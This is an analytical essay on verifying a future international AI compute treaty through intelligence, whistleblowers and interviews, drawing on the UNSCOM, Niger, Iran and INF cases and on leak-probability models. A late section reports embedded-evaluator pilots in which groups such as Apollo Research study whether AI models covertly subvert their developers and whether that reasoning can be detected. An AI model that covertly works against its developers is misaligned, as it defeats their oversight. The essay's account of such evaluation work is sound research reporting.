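The best-documented case of intelligence agencies damaging a verification system is that of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to make sure that it gave up its weapons of mass destruction. UNSCOM needed intelligence from the start. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) traced the inspectors' successes to leads such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and the Arms Control Association reported that UN resolutions asked governments to help. The scandal of 1999 concerned how much intelligence went from UNSCOM to governments.

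Press reports described two operations, one of which UNSCOM's leaders knew about. In that operation, inspectors listened to the radios of the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons from them. According to Time, Israel's intelligence service supplied scanners, which inspectors at first carried in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his colleagues worried that the Iraqis would search someone and find the equipment. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the United States had monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces in this way, on and off, for nearly three years.

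American officials admitted receiving the intercepts. They gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, which they described as a byproduct (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). They defended this by saying that Iraq had put the same organizations in charge of guarding Saddam and hiding the weapons. Whether Washington used the material against the regime remained in dispute. In January, Gellman (1999) cited confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan who said Annan had convincing evidence that it had. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* mentioned a competing newspaper report that Annan had told his staff he knew nothing of the alleged activities. CBS News quoted an official denial that any intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had served regime change.

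The other operation is harder to defend. UNSCOM had video cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. At least two worked for the CIA's clandestine service. Gellman's sources said that UNSCOM neither authorized the operation nor benefited from it, and one inspector said that the UN had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

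Washington told neither Butler nor his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, because it wanted access that didn't depend on a multinational body. It did tell their American deputy, so that headquarters staff wouldn't get in the way. Officials said they had weighed the risk of discrediting arms control and thought discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN building. The British intercepted his message and asked the US National Security Agency about it, but got no explanation.

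The story of the antennas is based on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found anything that didn't belong. But US spokesmen who had earlier denied placing covert agents on the teams declined to repeat the denial when Gellman asked. The account is probably broadly right, though the public evidence doesn't prove it.

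The disclosures made UNSCOM harder to rescue, but they did not end its inspections. UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British airstrikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. Springer explains in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Russia was calling for UNSCOM's elimination and that the charges could strengthen that campaign. Butler announced that he would not seek another term. He, Ekeus and Annan all worried that the affair would hamper the verification of future agreements. A State Department spokesman replied that Iraq was a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. A compute agreement would also be voluntary, which arguably makes such an affair more dangerous, since a Prover that feels cheated can leave.

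Iraq's fear of spying may have done more harm than the revelations. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to sensitive places such as his palaces and the offices of the security organization that protected him. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

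The Iraq case supports the last two steps of the argument against spying, and it is a strong reason not to presume that a Prover who refuses access is cheating. But Iraq faced a government that openly wanted Iraq's leader gone, and the spies used equipment and access that Iraq had granted to inspectors. An agency does not take advantage of inspectors in this way when it recruits an official in the Prover's ministry, but it would if it placed a recruiter in the Verifier's whistleblower office. A Prover who caught such a recruiter would have good reason to stop sending its employees there.

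One remedy is to keep intelligence officers out of the inspectorate. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing experts from governments. Baker and colleagues think a Prover might trust a third-party Verifier more readily than a rival. Coe and Vaynman agree that a neutral monitor could in principle avoid the tradeoff by reporting only whether a state is complying, but they warn that a rival may penetrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM. UNSCOM had borrowed American technicians because it lacked the technical resources. An inspectorate for AI chips would face the same difficulty because many of the people who understand these systems best work for companies in the countries it would be inspecting.

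## Why outside parties find intelligence hard to check

An inspectorate without its own experts depends on what governments choose to tell it, and most members of a large compute agreement would too. If the United States accused China of hiding a cluster of AI chips, the other members would have to decide whether to join in sanctions, but few could check for themselves whether the cluster existed. Baker and colleagues call intelligence activities "harder for third parties to verify" but don't define the phrase. Third-party verifiability is the extent to which someone other than the accuser and the accused can test a finding.

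An intelligence finding can be accurate even when outsiders cannot test it. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. According to *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, American officials recognized that publicity would help other countries stop Pakistan, but they kept the evidence to themselves. A false claim can also be easy to test, as with the forged documents about Iraqi uranium purchases that surfaced before the 2003 war.

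In a deal between two rivals, it may not matter much at first whether third parties can verify the intelligence, because either government can leave if it believes its own spies. But a government that wants other states to help punish a violation has to persuade some that it would never trust with its secrets. Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American leader who would show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia but also needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An honest Prover also needs outside checks, because without them it cannot clear its name when it is wrongly accused.

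### What makes a finding hard to test

Agencies withhold evidence mainly to protect the people and techniques behind it, known as sources and methods. If the United States published a transcript of calls between a hidden data center and its cooling supplier, the callers would switch phones. If it published a stolen purchase record, the Prover might trace the official who copied it, who could then go to prison or die. Carnegie and Carson call such harms "adaptation costs", because they arise when other people change their behavior. After the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, an internal CIA memo complained that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

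Disclosing intelligence does less harm when the target can't adapt, for example because it can't afford to move a nuclear plant underground. A target can easily adapt when the intelligence is about AI chips, since a few trucks could carry away thousands of them.

An agency could instead publish its conclusion without the sensitive details, a practice intelligence officers call "scrubbing". Carnegie and Carson argue that investigators often need the missing details to check the claim, and that other governments know the accuser has a stake in the outcome. In a compute agreement, the accuser might be the Prover's main competitor, which would benefit if the Prover had to shut down its data centers during an inquiry. The American officials who made claims about the chips used by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, represented the government that restricts China's chip supply.

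Even if an agency shares a document, others may not be able to tell where it came from. Police record everyone who handles a blood sample, known as a chain of custody, so that a court can rule out tampering. An agency that buys a hard drive from a defector has no such record for the years before the sale, and it will usually hide what happened afterward. The accuser, an informant who wants money, or someone who hopes to embarrass the agency could therefore have forged the evidence. A log that an AI chip had cryptographically signed would be a partial exception, because anyone with the right key could check the signature, but publishing the log would still alert the Prover to the theft.

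Finally, few countries can collect the intelligence they would need to check a claim themselves. Carnegie and Carson name the United States as the leader in intelligence collection and list eight other countries with strong capabilities. These nine countries may offer fewer than nine independent assessments, because allies that share reports can appear to confirm each other when they all rely on the same source.

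Baker and colleagues list third-party verifiability as a problem only for intelligence, but several of the obstacles also affect the other two personnel-based layers.

| Obstacle | Whistleblower reports | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sources | Serious, because details may identify the employee | Minor, because both sides know whom the inspector questioned |
| No chain of custody | Minor for files on the supervised computer, serious for an anonymous online tip | Minor if both sides keep a recording |
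| Forgery or invention | An employee may lie for a reward | The Prover may coach its staff |
| Accuser's interest | Serious if a rival runs the program | Serious if a rival chooses the questions and interprets the answers |
| Unequal capabilities | A neutral body could run the program, with the Prover's consent | A neutral body could ask the questions, with the Prover's consent |

Interviews are the easiest source for outsiders to check because several people can hear the same answer. A recording can prove that an engineer said there were forty people on the team, but outsiders would still have to find out whether that was true. Whistleblower reports resemble intelligence more than the original list of drawbacks suggests, because the Verifier would have to protect an employee's identity much as an agency protects an agent's.

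### Three disputed accusations

In early 2003, the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA asked Washington for its evidence and received documents in February. A CIA memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), records that an unnamed foreign government had supplied the documents, and that American officials had told the IAEA they were worried about their veracity.

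VOA reported that the IAEA obtained letters from Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the alleged contracts. The agency also discussed the charges with Iraq and Niger. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported that independent experts examined the documents too. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the specific allegations unfounded, according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. The CIA didn't dispute this in its memo four days later.

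Outsiders therefore resolved the question within weeks of receiving the documents. Their finding did not prevent the invasion, which began later that month, and it covered only one part of a much larger intelligence failure on Iraq.

The "alleged studies" on Iran took much longer to resolve. These documents appeared to describe Iranian work on uranium processing, high explosives and a missile warhead. The United States obtained them in 2004 and shared them with the IAEA in 2005. Iran called them forgeries. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies, so even Iran could not examine the evidence properly.

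LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, a commentary critical of the agency, recounts that ElBaradei and some of his advisers initially doubted the documents. New information seemed to corroborate them in early 2008, and they became the core of an IAEA assessment in November 2011. The commentary suggests that the United States, Britain, France and Israel may have been tempted to manufacture the corroboration because the IAEA was about to resolve the last open questions about Iran. That motive does not prove forgery, but governments that had seen neither the documents nor the new information could hardly rule it out.

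In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that, before the end of 2003, Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive. The agency had taken ten years to reach that judgment, and Iran still denied having had a weapons program.

The third dispute concerned the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The US State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, but American officials didn't name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. He didn't publish the underlying intelligence.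 NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the charge a few days later, more than four years after it became public.

Russia said its 9M729 missile had a range of 480 kilometers. In January 2019 it showed the missile's launch canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. American officials did not attend, arguing that a stationary display cannot show how far a missile flies. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that August, with Russia still denying that the missile violated it. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired 9M729 missiles at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine is not a neutral party, but other countries' experts can examine wreckage.

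The IAEA could test the Niger documents quickly because it had them and could compare them with genuine letters from a third government. It also helped that the documents were false, since one wrong signature can discredit a letter but a correct one does little to prove it genuine. Outsiders may therefore generally find it easier to refute an accusation than to confirm one. An accusation about AI chips would probably be more like the missile dispute, because a visitor can count the chips in a building but can't tell by looking at them what they were used to train last month.

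### Trusting a rival's self-interest

Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations. This approach is more useful when neither is complaining than when one accuses the other.

In a hypothetical case, a third country thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is cheating, and expects the United States to raise the alarm in 80 percent of real violations. If the United States would accuse an innocent China only 5 percent of the time, an accusation raises the third country's estimate from 20 to 80 percent. If the United States would accuse an innocent China 40 percent of the time, to hold back a competitor, an accusation raises the estimate to only 33 percent. American silence is informative in both cases, because it lowers the estimate to 5 percent at the lower rate of false accusations and to 8 percent at the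 higher rate.

Third countries can therefore take some comfort when both powers are content, but only if both would speak up about a violation. In the Pakistani case, Washington had evidence of a violation and kept quiet. Carnegie and Carson also argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken an international rule by showing how common cheating is and how much it threatens other states, so governments that understand this publicize violations selectively. A rival may therefore look for violations out of self-interest but not tell anyone else what it finds.

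### An international body that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson propose giving sensitive evidence to an international organization that can protect it. The organization would limit access to a few vetted staff, and its experts would compare the evidence with other sources. It would then publish a conclusion, perhaps writing one version of the report with the sensitive details and another without them. If it had its own inspectors, it could also use the evidence to decide where to send them, and publish what they found instead of the original intelligence.

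Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that national agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove what the agencies suspect. He notes that arms control agreements generally permit agencies to share intelligence with inspectors, but that the practice is controversial. It appears to have become more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

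Some evidence suggests that better protection of intelligence encourages sharing. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) combined new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA with an analysis of all known nuclear proliferation cases. They found that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. However, other changes in nuclear policy may have contributed, and the number of suspected facilities may have fallen partly because states hid them better.

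Interviews with staff at international organizations suggest that sensitive information rarely leaks, especially from small organizations with narrow tasks. One interviewee admitted that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organization's systems, but still considered the protection worthwhile because it kept most other states out. Keeping most states out would help little in an AI agreement between the United States and China, because the Prover would be one of the world's most capable hackers and the state with the most to gain from finding the source.

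The governments that supply the intelligence would also keep some control over the outcome, since they could report a rival's violation and ignore an ally's. Other members may not understand how the organization reaches its judgments. The IAEA compares a state's declaration with combined evidence from inspections, satellite images, trade databases and intelligence from other states, according to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank. According to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2012) commentary, many member states were not kept informed as the agency developed this approach.

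Most governments would still not see the evidence. They would rely on the international body's judgment instead of the accuser's, which is an improvement only if the body has a record of rejecting bad intelligence. The IAEA earned some trust in the Niger case, when it contradicted two of its most powerful members. A new AI agency would start without such a record.

### A rival's office or a neutral one

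States could have each rival run its own whistleblower office and interviews, or give both jobs to a neutral body. A rival has a strong reason to investigate thoroughly and probably employs people who understand AI. But other countries will discount its reports, and its presence may frighten the Prover's employees. A neutral body is more credible but may struggle to recruit experts, and if it takes an unproven accusation seriously, the accused may stop regarding it as neutral.

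A national office might get some of the benefits of neutrality by hiring interviewers from third countries. For example, an American office in Beijing could employ interviewers from Brazil and Switzerland, who would keep their own copies of the recordings. If Washington later claimed that an engineer had confessed to hiding chips, the Brazilian and Swiss governments could check the claim against the recording without relying on an American translation or summary.

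The interviewers would still be working for one side, since Washington would pay them and might choose whom they questioned. They could vouch only for what they had heard, not for an intercepted call that had prompted the interview. UNSCOM's trouble with borrowed staff who served their own governments is a reason to vet the interviewers carefully. They would also have to know enough about AI to notice an implausible answer. Hiring outsiders would therefore modestly improve a bilateral system but not replace a neutral one. It would be cheap, however, and the two rivals could do it without first creating an international agency.

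### Turning a tip into a check that others can repeat

If inspectors can find fresh evidence of a violation, other governments don't need to see the original tip. Baker and colleagues offer a list of increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings. After the logistics manager's report that 4,000 chips never reached their declared data center, the Verifier could respond in these steps:

1. **Request clarification.** The Verifier asks the Prover what happened to the shipment. A permanent commission like the one under the ABM Treaty could deal with such questions quietly. The explanation may be innocent, such as a late delivery, but someone still has to check it.
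2. **Focus the investigation.** The Verifier questions more employees and inspects more chips and data centers than usual, concentrating on the suspicious area. The IAEA sometimes re-establishes the whole physical inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive. An AI inspectorate could similarly count every chip in the data center. The expense would give the Prover a reason to keep accurate records.
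3. **Make verification more intrusive.** The Prover could allow compliance tests to reveal more than whether it passed, and could let people inspect its declarations directly, starting with its own employees and perhaps ending with the Verifier reading its code. A few kilobytes of output could be enough to leak an algorithm.
4. **Demand a precautionary pause.** In an extreme case, the Prover would have to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would be very costly. It would also stop only violations on declared chips, so the 4,000 missing ones could keep running in their warehouse.
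5. **Apply partial penalties or threats.** The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or make a penalty likely but not certain. This is meant to deter a Prover from building up a large violation out of many small ambiguous ones.

Counting the chips would do the most to help third parties verify a reported shortage. A Brazilian inspector can repeat an American's count, and neither has to know who reported the shortage. If chips are missing, the count shows everyone that the declaration was false, though not where the chips went. Pauses and penalties produce no such evidence, and a state that punishes a Prover because of a secret tip is asking others to trust intelligence they can't easily check.

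A focused check can also expose the source. If inspectors go straight to one shipment, the Prover will ask who knew about it. The Verifier could reduce this risk by including the shipment in a batch of checks that look routine, or by waiting a few weeks. But waiting would give the Prover more time to replace the missing chips, so the Verifier would have to weigh the employee's safety against the risk of losing the evidence.

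If the suspicion concerns what known chips are running, counting them won't help. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that one state can reliably learn much about another's computations without its cooperation. They propose running the tests in a neutral data center whose equipment both sides have inspected:

- The Prover's own data center produces cryptographic commitments to the records of its work, similar to the hash in the whistleblower program.
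- The Prover sends the encrypted records to the neutral center, where the commitments show whether they are the original ones.
- The Verifier's tests run on the records there, without either side seeing the other's secrets. Both sides receive the results, and the center deletes the records.

Harack and colleagues add that several neutral centers in different jurisdictions could provide independent checks after a "red flag" or a political dispute. This would come close to the ideal, because a third country could rerun the test without seeing any intelligence. But no existing system fully achieves it, and they expect that verifying rules on data center computations would take a few years of serious preparation. The centers also couldn't check chips outside the scheme, such as the missing 4,000, which would produce no records to test until inspectors found them.

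### How MIRI's draft treaty pools intelligence

Under MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, member states' intelligence services and domestic police forces would coordinate to find existing chips. They would combine their own intelligence with mandatory reports, supply chain records, power consumption data, public information, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections.

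The Executive Council that governs the agreement would begin with the United States and China as members and could later admit other states. Because the two don't trust each other, the draft supports independent efforts by each to verify compliance. This is a realistic way to reassure Washington and Beijing, but it offers much less to a third country, which would contribute information to a system run by the two states it might most want to check.

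Pooling intelligence helps with one of the obstacles. A single report of a hidden cluster could come from a forger or a competitor, but it becomes more credible if power data from a utility and shipping records from another country point to the same building. The sources have to be independent, because agreement among five agencies adds nothing if they all received the tip from the same defector.

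The draft would ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A group just over this limit would be hard to find, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in a small room. An agency might learn about such a group from an informant, but the owner could easily move it before inspectors from another country arrived.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

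AI companies have begun a small experiment in letting outsiders check claims that the public can't check itself. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, promised to match this. That month, both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord calling for outside assessment.

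Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company says it can't publish all its evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its example is information about compute, which a compute agreement would need to verify.

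Accenture is a weaker witness than METR because of its business ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

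OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower than "embedded" might suggest. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behavior such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

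Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has the most fully described terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that they may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, though they can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavorable.

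The rule on what employees say is especially relevant to whistleblowing and interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, and Apollo can then explain how much the redactions matter.

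An inspector in a compute agreement could not accept the first part of that rule, because it would let the Prover block any confession that the inspector couldn't confirm elsewhere. But the right to describe the gaps is worth copying, because a Verifier that must protect its sources could at least tell other states which sites it visited, what it asked to see and what the Prover refused.

Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these limits fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Judging by the published terms, he is probably right. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

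As of late November 2026, outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and signed agreements with OpenAI. Apollo has not given a starting date, so its full results are unlikely before the spring of 2027. If the pilots go well, the evaluators will be able to confirm how particular models behaved in the periods they examined and whether the company's tests would have caught certain problems. They will not be able to confirm that a company has no undeclared models or hidden data centers, because their access covers only the agreed subjects. The companies also invite the evaluators and could decline to renew the invitation, and nobody has yet tried the arrangement on a government accused of breaking a treaty.

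## What effectiveness means and why it is unclear

Baker and colleagues describe all three personnel-based layers as having "unclear effectiveness." A layer can be effective in one way and not in another. The researchers judged each method by how likely it was to quickly detect a violation by a "highly motivated major government" and how often it would raise a false alarm. This is a demanding test, because a whistleblower program might catch every careless company and still miss a state that had planned around it.

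### Detection, false alarms, speed and deterrence

Detection probability is the chance that the Verifier notices a real violation within a given time. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), inspectors following International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards standards aim for about 90 percent when a state diverts a significant amount of nuclear material. An engineer's loyalty is much harder to measure than nuclear material.

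A false alarm is a report or finding that points to a violation where there is none. An employee may send a false report because they misread a shipping record, hold a grudge or want a reward. Larger honest workforces produce more false alarms because anyone in them can make a mistake. If 10,000 people work in a country's declared AI industry, and one in 100,000 sends a mistaken report each year, the Verifier has about a 10 percent chance of receiving at least one in a given year.

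Speed matters because large-scale compute use lasts for months, and a warning that arrives after two years may be too late to stop it. Baker and colleagues point out that checking more often makes most methods faster, at a roughly proportional cost. Past some point, more frequent checks achieve little because governments need days to ask for an explanation and decide what to do. This approach works for scheduled visits and interviews but not for defectors, because nobody can schedule a defection.

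Deterrence means the Prover decides not to cheat because it fears detection. Suppose a violation brings the Prover a benefit *b* if it goes undetected and a loss *c* if it is detected. Cheating leaves the Prover worse off, on average, when the probability of detection is higher than *b*/(*b* + *c*). The Verifier therefore needs a probability above 25 percent if the loss is three times the benefit, and above 80 percent if the loss is only a quarter of the benefit.

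The Prover will act on its own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might publish some details of a verification system and keep others secret, so that a Prover has to worry about methods it doesn't know. A program that catches few violators might therefore still deter some states, at least until one cheats and gets away with it.

### "Unclear" and "low"

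A method whose effectiveness is unclear may catch most violations or almost none, so the Verifier has reason to run trials and not to depend on the method until they are finished. If the Verifier knew that effectiveness was low, meaning that the method misses most violations, it would have reason to spend the money on something else.

Surprisingly, then, Baker and colleagues also say that each layer "could verify compliance on its own" if states built it fully. They can say this partly because a layer only has to cover all four subgoals with methods that "at least plausibly" meet their criteria, such as robustness, confidentiality and cost. A layer can meet that standard without anyone having shown that it catches a cheating state.

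Some of the conflict remains. The paper says it outlines plausible defenses against every way it found to circumvent the main methods. But it doesn't really close off one way around whistleblower programs, which is a team so loyal and compartmentalized that every accomplice lies. Its conclusion, that the human layers would offer "some assurances" with limited preparation, is more cautious and probably fairer. States should not rely on any of the three alone.

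Their list of research challenges does little to reduce the uncertainty because it leaves out the human layers. A problem qualified only if it was difficult, neglected relative to its difficulty and potentially important, and if solving it would not create technology that is easy to abuse. Better lie detection fails the last condition. The research was also unclassified, and much of what governments know about the success rate of spies is presumably secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which estimates how large a data center a state could hide, concludes that public information gives little idea of what agencies can achieve by combining all their methods.

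Hardware research has at least attracted some money. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and in 2025 announced an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware-based mechanisms. The pilot programs and adversarial tests that Baker and colleagues recommend for such devices would also suit the human layers. For example, a company could ask volunteers to hide a harmless project from mock inspectors. This might show how often interviews expose a rehearsed story, but would reveal little about how people behave when their own government could imprison them.

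### A model of insiders who might talk

A simple model shows which facts matter most. Suppose *N* people know enough about a violation to report it, and each does so within a year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the Verifier receives at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one person stays silent for a year, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that everyone does. The inputs in the following examples are illustrative and don't come from data on AI projects.

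If *p* is 0.5 percent, one insider in 200 reports each year. The chance of at least one report within a year is then 78 percent for a team of 300 and 10 percent for a team of 20. To reach the nuclear benchmark of 90 percent, each member of the large team would need a yearly chance of reporting of about 0.8 percent, and each member of the small team about 11 percent. If the violation is a training run shorter than a year, the large team's 78 percent falls to 53 percent for a six-month run and 31 percent for a three-month run.

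The assumption that people decide independently is doubtful. The same security service has vetted everyone on a secret project, and they may all believe the project protects their country. If there is an even chance that the whole team is loyal and nobody would report, the 78 percent falls to 39 percent.

Waiting also helps less when the whole team may be loyal. If the Verifier had an independent 39 percent chance of receiving a report each year, its chance of receiving one within three years would be 77 percent. The possibility that the whole team is loyal lowers this to 49 percent, and the chance can never exceed 50 percent, however long the Verifier waits. A first year without a report makes it more likely that the team is loyal, so the chance of a report in the second year falls to 14 percent.

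The model fits whistleblowing best. If inspectors can interview a team's members, each additional person has to tell a story that agrees with all the others, so a larger team may be at greater risk of detection than the formula implies. An intelligence agency may need only one recruit, or none.

### What a tip is worth

After receiving a tip, a Verifier can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a violation is by comparing how often guilty and innocent Provers would produce such a tip. Suppose that 5 percent of Provers cheat in a given year and that an innocent Prover has a 10 percent chance of setting off a false alarm.

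If 50 of 1,000 Provers were cheating, each with a team of 300, about 39 of them would produce a tip, as would 95 of the 950 innocent Provers. About 39 of the 134 tips, or 29 percent, would therefore come from Provers that were cheating. If the cheating Provers used teams of 20 instead, they would produce only about 5 of 100 tips.

| Team behind the violation | Chance of a tip if there is a violation | Probability of a violation after a tip | Probability after a year without one |
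|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people | 78% | 29% | 1.3% |
| 300 people, with an even chance that all are loyal | 39% | 17% | 3.5% |
| 20 people | 10% | 5% | 5% |

In this example, a tip gives the Verifier no evidence of a 20-person violation, because a tip is just as likely if the Prover is innocent. The absence of a tip is equally uninformative. Confining a violation to 20 people reduces the number who could send a true report, but thousands of honest employees elsewhere in the Prover's AI industry could still send a mistaken one.

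The Verifier can make tips more informative by screening them. If it cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent without losing any true reports, a tip would raise the estimated probability of a violation to 80 percent for the large team and 33 percent for the small one. Screening might therefore be a better use of money than advertising for more reports.

### Estimating how often people talk

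The results depend heavily on *p*. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes 2016) is one widely publicized attempt to estimate it. Grimes wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon be exposed. He assumed that leaks happen at random and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes a secret. His formula treats the yearly chance of a leak as a rate, so it gives lower results than the simple model when that chance is high. For 300 people and a *p* of 0.5 percent, it gives a 54 percent chance of exposure after one year instead of 78 percent.

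Grimes estimated *p* from three American secrets that had been exposed. He assumed that each secret's chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time it came out, and calculated a minimum value of *p* from the number of people and years involved.

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Minimum yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
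| Tuskegee experiment, which denied penicillin to men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Even the highest of these estimates is only about a twentieth of the 0.5 percent in the examples above. A team of 300 would have about a 7 percent chance of exposure in a year at the highest estimate and about 0.1 percent at the lowest. At the lowest estimate, a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants would almost certainly fail within four years. But by the same estimate, 313 people, a number much closer to the size of a secret AI project, could keep a secret for 40 years with no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure.

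Grimes deliberately chose numbers that favored the conspirators. His 30,000 for PRISM was the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably didn't know about the program. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis that became the best-known part of the scandal. Using 28 instead raises *p* to about 0.44 percent, close to the illustrative figure. That is probably too high, since the problems went well beyond hair analysis, but it shows that the choice of headcount alone can change the estimate eighteenfold.

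*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) argues that nobody can count the conspiracies that remain secret, so nobody knows what share of all conspiracies fail. Estimates based on exposed cases may therefore be too high. Grimes acknowledges this possibility but thinks his other assumptions more than compensate for it. Hagen also argues that people often ignore or disbelieve leaks. The FBI case supports this, because Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors over five years before he exposed the tests. Hagen adds that many plots need only temporary secrecy. A state that wants to train a forbidden model, for example, needs secrecy only until training ends.

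Other critics criticized the mathematics. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), a reader complained that Grimes had overlooked well-known statistical models in which probabilities change over time, and Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the research flawed. One equation was wrong for groups whose size changes. It let the total chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equation and said that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version but still assumes that past silence has no bearing on future leaks, which would be a mistake for a team that may be entirely loyal.

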